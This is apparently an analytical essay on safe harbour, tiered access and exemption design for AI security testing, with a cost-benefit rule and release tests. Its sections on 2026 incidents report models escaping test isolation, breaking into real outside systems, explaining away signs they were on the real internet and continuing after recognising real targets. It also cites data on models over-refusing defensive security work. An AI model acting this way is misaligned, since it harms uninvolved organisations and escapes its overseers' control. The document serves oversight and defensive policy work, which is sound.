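*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public interest research. It omits most details to protect the researchers. In the one case it describes, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced existing work, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. Replacing suspended subscriptions soon costs hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney could also block the person's credit card and email address.

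According to the paper, many researchers waited for someone else to go first, shared findings only with close contacts, or chose milder topics than the ones that worried them. The 23 authors based this on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They acknowledged that their sample left out anyone who had given up on such research altogether, so it can't show how common the problem was.

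The authors asked companies for two commitments:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company wouldn't sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, and would waive any terms of service that banned their work. Somebody other than the company would have a say in whether they had acted in good faith.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, have independent reviewers assess research proposals, and offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

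In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues' blog post *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* announced an open letter making a similar proposal to the companies.

One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" replies that legal protection would depend on conduct, which a court could examine afterwards, so an attacker would gain nothing by making that claim. Judging conduct afterwards works for lawsuits, but it works less well for access to dangerous answers, because nobody can take back instructions for a weapon. The paper accepts that technical exemptions might need review in advance, and suggests that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers, give them access keys and take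 responsibility for any misuse.

Companies have adopted only parts of the paper's proposals. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the paper called the scope ambiguous. Anthropic's 2025 policy keeps the "sole determination" wording that the paper had objected to. OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney already had some form of appeal when the paper came out. Neither the CVP nor Daybreak leaves the vetting decision to a university or nonprofit. The Daybreak users who lost access in August 2026 reached support staff who couldn't restore it.

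The proposed commitments protect a researcher's account and legal position, but even full adoption wouldn't have given researchers a model with its filters off. The commitments are therefore more useful to people who test safeguards than to people who measure what a model can do.

### No safe harbour in ten state bills

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven US states in August. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten regulates researchers or makes them liable, but none has a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an AI model. Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, was mainly concerned with people who use a model to test other systems.

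Disclose.io expects the bills to affect those people indirectly. Michigan's bill requires large developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", whether or not the system's owner agreed to it. The bill applies only to disasters with more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and an ordinary penetration test causes nothing close to that. But a developer that must document how it prevents such attacks has another reason to block an unclear request. Disclose.io labels this an inference, and notes that the companies were already refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

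Connecticut's law comes closest to helping. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization" or beyond what the owner granted, so an authorised test doesn't count as one. But the law doesn't stop an AI company from treating the test as misuse.

### When tests reached outside systems

In 2026, several tests run with lowered safeguards reached real systems unrelated to the tests. One led to the intrusion that Hugging Face had to investigate without help from commercial models.

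| Who ran the test | What was lowered | Which boundary failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on its own models | Filters off, refusals reduced | The models broke out of an isolated environment through an unknown flaw in an internal server |
| Irregular, on Claude models | Filters and monitoring off, safety training kept | A mistake had left the network open to the internet |
| Irregular, on OpenAI models | Reduced safeguards | The same kind of mistake |
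| AISI, on Anthropic and OpenAI models | Cybersecurity filters off | AISI had allowed internet access, and only the instructions set limits |

OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5 the company took a compromised internal server offline, and it resumed its hacking tests two days later. Starting July 8, models reached the internet through a different flaw in the same software. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, about a week after the intrusion at Hugging Face.

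Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed this. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude had accessed the internet and broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by July 30, and neither had noticed the break-ins. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had told it about a similar case involving OpenAI's models, in which the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website.

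AISI noticed its own case on July 28, when a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. They occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents used material that others had left online, so the gap between the models may be partly due to chance. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but said that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

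### Missing filters and weak isolation

The missing filters mattered. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in Irregular's tests. OpenAI says its public filters would have flagged its models' high-risk answers in the test that led to Hugging Face. But that test involved writing exploits, so leaving the filters on would also have interfered with measuring the models' hacking skill.

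Turning off the filters isn't enough to cause an incident, though. In AISI's test, 112 of the 122 runs stayed within bounds even with the internet available. Six of Anthropic's runs went bad, about one in 23,500, but many of the others probably couldn't reach the internet, so this rate is a poor guide to how often an unfiltered model misbehaves when it can.

In Irregular's tests, a closed network would probably have prevented the harm, because Claude didn't try to break out and only used a connection that should not have existed. AISI could also have closed the network, though its test would have been somewhat less realistic, since human attackers download tools from the internet. OpenAI's case is more troubling because its environment had no direct internet access, and the models got out by using the kind of hacking skill that filters normally restrict. Turning off the filters can therefore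 weaken the isolation, so a test environment that safely holds a public model may not hold the same model without its safeguards.

The instructions also affected how the models behaved. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude often mistook real systems for part of the exercise. AISI named some systems as off limits but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions also made the task look impossible unless the agents went outside the intended limits. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and setup of its Codex tool could cut models' tendency to attack outside systems to under 1% of the earlier level. Clear instructions take little effort to write and interfere less with a skill test than filters do, but a model can ignore them.

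Claude's safety training stayed on but gave uneven protection. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models act as intended). By the end of August, it also blamed two alignment problems: the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

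### New conditions for testers

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them with new conditions. It asked every organisation that runs such tests with reduced safeguards to commit to the following:

- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and check this before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close human supervision before the real test begins.
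- Confirm that the task is solvable, because models look for other routes when it isn't.
- State in every prompt what the model may and may not touch.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also recommends writing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment that may turn out to be false. It was preparing similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5, which also runs without the cybersecurity safeguards. Some ordinary exempted customers may therefore face comparable conditions.

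AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such simulations let testers study this behaviour without exposing real systems to it.

OpenAI promised in August to review how it approves requests for lowered safeguards or internet access in outside tests. For its own high-risk tests, it now bans even indirect internet access and puts two separate layers of network controls around the models. After a serious alert, staff should pause the test unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It made that estimate in hindsight, and in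 June an alert did reach staff, who let the test continue.

These conditions address the failures that occurred, but they also make independent testing more expensive. Unlike a national institute, a small university group may not be able to afford engineers to build a secure environment and people to watch it.

### The dispute over AISI's access

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI for testing. The company had declined to submit the model, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reported that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

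Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior US official called it "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, says the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners.

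By the time the request became public, the companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI could presumably have used these models like any other customer, but the ordinary filters would have made it hard to measure what they could do.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) attributes the reversal to lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the change also covers unreleased models from Google DeepMind. The next day Narayan said AISI would keep its early access, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

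It is less clear who kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic's decision, but The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) calls it a request. The first reports presented the decision as Anthropic's own. The official's remark about "every new frontier model" suggests the policy may have predated the September reports, which would support Butcher's account. AISI's incident with Mythos 5 a month earlier may also have made Anthropic more cautious, but none of these reports establishes that.

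### Testing by permission

The October reversal allows American companies to share models with AISI but doesn't oblige them to. A company can leave AISI out of a release, as happened with Mythos 5.1, and the institute then has no independent way to get an unfiltered copy. The US government can also stop access, so even a company that wants outside testing can't guarantee it.

When one tester is missing, others can't always replace it. AISI argued in 2024 that government evaluators are better placed to use national security information in their tests. The US government has such information too, but it may use different tests, and its classified results may be unavailable to researchers or other countries.

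Longpre and colleagues also worried that letting companies choose their own evaluators creates a conflict of interest, because a tester who hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company. There is no sign that AISI did this, and it published an account of its July incident that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself. But AISI is funded by the government and doesn't depend on company contracts, whereas a private testing firm could lose much of its business if a single customer left.

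Researchers don't need permission to test models they can download, which is one reason so much of the research that Longpre and colleagues knew of in 2024 used Meta's Llama models. This is still possible, but anyone worried about the strongest models gets the results late. AISI found in 2026 that two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that could test only downloadable models would be measuring skills that the public, and some attackers, had already had access to for months.

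## Choosing and testing a tiered-access design

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can decide who uses it and for what, but it loses that control over any copy people download. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) recommended "controlled, arm's length interactions" with a model as an alternative to open release. The developer has to restrict how people use the model and stop them from removing those restrictions by modifying it. Tiered exemptions are a version of structured access in which vetted users face fewer restrictions than everyone else. A designer has five main choices to make, and each option fails in its own way.

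### How each design goes wrong

| Choice | One option, and how it fails | The other option, and how it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Default | On: covers traffic nobody considered | Off: approved users stay blocked until someone turns it on |
| What the exemption attaches to | A person: covers everything that person does | A project or single request: one wrong setting causes a false block |
| Method | Relaxed filter: the model may still refuse | Separate model: anyone who gets in meets few refusals |
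| Approval record can't be read | Strict: a fault blocks every approved user at once | Permissive: a fault turns the filters off |
| Tiers | A few broad ones: people get more than they need | Many narrow ones: ordinary jobs cross a boundary |

Exemptions are better left off by default on any account that several people or programs share, because users complain about false blocks but rarely about overbroad exemptions, as with Anthropic's contractors. The default matters less for a one-person account, where an exemption can't cover other users' traffic.

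Attaching an exemption to a person makes it clear who is responsible, while a project or request setting narrows what it covers. A designer can require an approved person, an enabled project and a request marked for exemption, so that a stolen project key alone isn't enough to use the exemption. If a request fails one of these conditions, the error message should identify which one.

Exemptions can also end automatically. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a framework for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, suggests that access could lapse unless the user renews it, or end when a particular task is finished, such as finding and patching the flaws in one program. An end date also removes access from people who have changed jobs.

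Besides relaxing a filter or retraining a general model, the framework includes the option of offering a narrow model that is good at security work and little else. A thief who gained access to it couldn't also use it for biology. The company could train a smaller model to copy only the relevant skills, or disrupt the large model's knowledge of other subjects. Researchers still need to show that these methods remove enough of the other capabilities and leave a useful model.

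For the most dangerous work, the developer or a government could keep the model to itself, run the simulated attack, and give the customer a report. A power company, for example, could have its systems tested without anyone outside getting access to the model. But whoever ran the tests could cover only a limited number of systems, and their records would list the weak points of every organisation they had tested.

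When the software can't read the approval record, keeping the filters on is usually safer, because an attacker might otherwise cause a fault deliberately to turn them off. In 2025 Anthropic considered a similar fault, in which the filters themselves go down and harmful requests get answers instead of errors. The company would regard that as worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was available.

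A compromise is for the system to remember the last valid approval for a few hours. If it did so for four hours, people who were working when a two-hour fault began could mostly carry on, but so could someone whose access the company withdrew during the fault. That seems acceptable for malware analysis but too lenient for research on attacks on power grids.

A strict system should also report the problem. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, a user can get a 401 error if their login has expired, and a 404 error if the model name is wrong or the request comes from outside the approved workspace. These errors are easier to diagnose than ordinary filters applied without notice.

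### How many tiers

Most of the research proposals have three or four levels. Carter and Butchello's framework for biological AI tools, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, has four. These tools are models trained on biological data, for example to design proteins. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, set the checks according to both the tool's risk and the form of access:

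| Risk of the tool | Who may have a full copy | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| Low | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Everyone |
| Medium | Identified users who also have a reason to use it | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| High | Identified users with a specific project that needs it | Identified users who also have a reason to use it |

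Keeping a tool behind an API lowers the vetting requirement by one step, because the developer can still monitor and restrict its use. A general email and affiliation check is enough at the lower levels, while a high-risk download requires proof of the project, such as a grant document or a call to a colleague who knows the plans.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. They would place each system in the highest tier indicated by any of their measures, which include autonomy. A model that writes an exploit on request could therefore be in a lower tier than an equally skilled agent that works for days with authority to act. The CVP and Daybreak, by contrast, define their tiers mainly by type of work. Some tests reached outside systems in 2026, so a separate limit on autonomy looks sensible.

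*BioTIER* (2026), which describes the biology test that SecureBio ran repeatedly, supports dividing access more finely. Its categories would let a company restrict questions about the most dangerous pathogens even for verified researchers. An extra tier like this is worth having only if it changes who qualifies, what they may do or how the company supervises them, since otherwise it just adds administrative work.

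### The case for checking users instead of requests

The best evidence that companies need outside proof of permission comes from a student competition. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts students wrote while defending live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. The refusal rate was 21.8% when students mentioned that they were authorised and 11.6% when they didn't.

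Students may have mentioned permission more often when the task sounded dangerous, which would explain part of the difference. The researchers therefore removed the mention from refused prompts, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, since a model may answer on a second try anyway, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a sentence in the prompt to establish permission.

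A payment rarely shows what the money is for, so banks run "know your customer" checks and watch for unusual transactions. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes this approach for biological AI, because current tools can't reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous. A university or company would vouch for its researchers, software would screen the model's output, and the host would look for behaviour that doesn't fit the stated project. For example, a flu vaccine researcher could keep designing virus-like proteins, but the same designs from someone who had registered to study mitochondria would prompt a review.

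Institutions could also sponsor independent researchers, which would help people who can't get Red Team Access on their own. A riskier proposal is for providers to share a list of users who have lost access, so that those users can't move to another provider. A shared list would also spread mistakes. If OpenAI had listed the people it removed from Daybreak Blue in August, they might have lost their accounts with other providers too. Feldman and colleagues leave the appeals process to each host, but a shared list would make appeals much more important.

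They acknowledge that a state could set up a front institution, that a genuine researcher could misuse access slowly, and that nobody yet knows the right thresholds for raising an alarm. *BioTIER* adds the risk of credential sharing and the difficulty of verifying intent as well as identity. The bank comparison shows that a large system can run with identity checks, but not how many weapons projects those checks would stop.

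Carter and Butchello interviewed people about six existing or planned schemes, and spoke to 15 others. Smaller organisations struggled to pay for hosting, lawyers and staff to check users. Interviewees also warned that the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions, particularly over newer ones in poorer countries. One said some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. These interviews help identify problems but can't show how well a scheme prevents misuse. After publishing the framework, NTI said its next steps were to define the risk tiers clearly and help build a platform to demonstrate managed access.

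### When lifting a filter pays

A simple rule can help decide which activities to open to approved users. Take a request that the filter would stop. Let *q* be the chance that it is misuse, *B* the value lost by blocking it if it is legitimate, and *H* the harm from allowing it if it is misuse. Lifting the filter pays on average when the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm:

(1 − *q*) × *B* > *q* × *H*

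This is the same as:

*q* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose explaining a piece of malware saves an analyst $100 of work, and a misused explanation causes $20,000 of harm on average. The highest acceptable misuse rate is 100 / 20,100, or about 0.5%, so the company should lift the filter if fewer than one request in 200 is misuse. Now suppose help with attacking a power grid is worth $1,000 to an honest tester, but misuse causes $10 million of harm. The limit is then 1,000 / 10,001,000, or about one request in 10,000.

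Vetting lowers *q*. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, 100 of them malicious. It assumes that everyone sends the same number of requests and that all requests from malicious users are misuse. The filter stops every request, whether it is legitimate or misuse.

| Who gets access | *q* | Malware analysis (limit 0.5%) | Power grid attack (limit 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1% | Keep the filter | Keep the filter |
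| Those who pass a review that stops 95% of malicious applicants and 5% of honest ones | 5 / 9,410 ≈ 0.05% | Lift it | Keep the filter |
| Those who pass a review that stops 99% and 20% | 1 / 7,921 ≈ 0.013% | Lift it | Keep the filter |

The ordinary review is enough for malware analysis, but even the strict review narrowly fails for the power grid. To lift the power-grid filter, the company would need further safeguards, such as network limits or close supervision, to lower *q* or *H*.

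The first result is fragile. If malicious users send ten times as many requests as honest ones, *q* after the ordinary review rises to 50 / 9,455, or about 0.53%, and malware analysis fails as well. A real filter also stops misuse more often than honest work. If it stops 90% of misuse and 10% of honest requests, and everyone again sends the same number, misuse makes up about 0.48% of the stopped requests, only just under the limit. A company that instead uses the share of misuse in all its traffic will therefore lift filters too readily.

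The answer also depends on the customer. *Asymmetry by Design* rates defenders on how securely they can use AI and how much others depend on them. Weak security raises *q* because thieves can take over the account more easily, and *B* is higher when others depend heavily on the defender. Both may be high for a small hospital, so it may be best to help it secure its account before lifting the filter.

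### What the rule leaves out

The hardest number to estimate is *H*. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that confident figures for the risk of catastrophic harm from AI-assisted weapons weren't yet feasible. Using the most likely figure can greatly understate the average harm. If misuse of the power grid help has a 99% chance of causing $1 million of harm and a 1% chance of causing $1 billion, the average is about $11 million. A company that used $1 million would set its limit about eleven times too high.

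Credential theft can change *q* suddenly. An honest red team's account may go from a misuse rate near zero on Monday to one near 100% on Tuesday. The average across all approved accounts barely moves, so the rule can't replace monitoring or a quick way to turn off a single account.

*B* and *H* also fall on different people. The customer and the AI company gain from the exemption, while a hospital with no connection to either may suffer the attack. A company that counts only its own losses will set *H* too low. Competition makes this worse because, as *Asymmetry by Design* points out, developers have a commercial reason to offer access with less monitoring than their rivals. A company can underestimate *B* in the same way, because a researcher who fixes a flaw in widely used software protects many people who never hear about it.

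Under the rule, enough small benefits can outweigh a disaster. Someone who rejects this would ban certain activities for everyone, however low *q* is. Both companies do this with their lists of banned uses.

Finally, *H* should include only the harm that the exemption adds. If an attacker can get the same help from an open-weight model, the added harm is small. *B* is smaller too, since honest users can switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did. Safeguards built into a downloadable model don't change this much, because users can remove them. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing.

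Many specialised biology tools are already open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. In another survey, only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. But a novice may not be able to use such a tool without help from a general model, so open access to the tool doesn't reduce *H* to zero. The company should repeat the calculation whenever a much better open model appears.

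### A test before every release

A good design can still fail in operation, so the company needs a test that checks exemptions in both directions. The table shows the expected results for a programme with a defensive tier and an offensive one:

| Test request | No approval | Defensive tier | Offensive tier | Approval withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an ordinary log | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
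| Analyse malware that the filter normally stops | Block | Answer | Answer | Block |
| Write an exploit for a test server | Block | Block | Answer | Block |
| Ask for something banned in every tier | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Ask a restricted biology question | Block | Block | Block | Block |

An answer in a "Block" cell suggests that the exemption is too broad or the filter is faulty. A block in an "Answer" cell is a false block if the user has approval. The company should test all 20 combinations on each model through every access route, including endpoints, apps, cloud platforms and internal tools. Six routes and three models would require 360 tests, which software can run automatically.

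The list of routes should come from traffic records, as in the inventory check. In May 2025, Anthropic said it was testing whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products. Its contractors' traffic began to skip the filters the same month.

Some test requests would be dangerous if a filter turned out to be off. The company can instead send a harmless phrase that it has trained the filter to block, much as antivirus firms use a harmless file that their products are built to detect. This shows whether the filter is running on a route, but not whether it recognises real misuse.

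The company should repeat the whole test after each update to a model, filter or client app. When OpenAI changed the default for GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, such a test would have shown new blocks in software that omitted the request setting. Three further checks are worth adding:

- Make the approval record unavailable and see whether each tier behaves as the designer intended.
- Withdraw an approval and time how long the account keeps its exemption.
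- Send the same request with and without a statement of permission, since the statement may itself affect the answer.

A few successful test requests are weak evidence that a filter rarely blocks permitted work. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of permitted requests has about a 5% chance of letting 300 independent test requests through in a row. A company that wants 95% confidence that the false-block rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 permitted test requests with none blocked.

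Outside evaluators could run the same test. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), the company gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI and its US counterpart so they could evaluate its skills and safeguards. To test an exemption, evaluators would also need ordinary accounts and accounts whose approval the company had withdrawn.

### Measuring failures in daily use

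Three figures cover the main failures. The example shows one invented month:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False block rate | 1,200 blocked out of 100,000 permitted requests from approved users | 1.2% |
| Overbroad exemption rate | 500 requests without approval out of 99,300 that skipped the filter | 0.5% |
| Time to restore access | Five users waited 2, 5, 9, 30 and 288 hours | Median 9 hours, longest 12 days |

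Staff can find false blocks by reviewing a random sample of blocked requests and deciding which ones the tier permitted. They can't do this for customers with zero data retention, so the company has to rely on test accounts or those customers' own reports.

The company also has to decide what counts as a block. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of security agents, checks for both refusal phrases in the model's text and filter signals from the provider. On one benchmark it counts a refusal only if the task ends in failure, while on another it counts any refusal, even if the agent later gets the right answer. Companies should publish both figures, because a block that disappears on a second try disrupts the work much less than one that ends the task.

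A single average can hide how often models refuse the tasks that matter most. In the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, the models refused no requests for log analysis, but they refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 43.8% of requests for help with securing systems. Campbell and colleagues also recommend measuring how refusals affect the finished work.

A company should measure overbroad exemptions as a share of the traffic that skipped the filter. In the earlier example of a billion daily requests, the 400,000 unexplained ones were only 0.04% of all traffic, but 4% of the unfiltered traffic. The company should also report how long each gap lasted.

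Restoration times should include users who are still waiting. If the user in the table who has waited 288 hours still has no access, a company that counts only solved cases would report a median of 7 hours instead of 9 and leave out the longest wait.

### What companies publish today

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives any of these three figures regularly in its programme guides. The numbers they do publish measure related things:

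| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks of approved users | No rate, though it admits that they happen | No rate, but completion rates by tier on one test of advanced requests |
| Overbroad exemptions | An account of the contractor case, but no regular figure | No figure |
| Time to restore access | Target times for new applications only | No target, only the delay before a changed setting takes effect |

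Anthropic published more about the filters themselves in 2025. In tests before release, the filters blocked 64.6% of one public set of hazardous-knowledge questions, 72.3% of a virology test, and all the material from an internal trial about planning an attack. The company didn't expect to reach 100% on the two public tests, because both omit the most dangerous questions.
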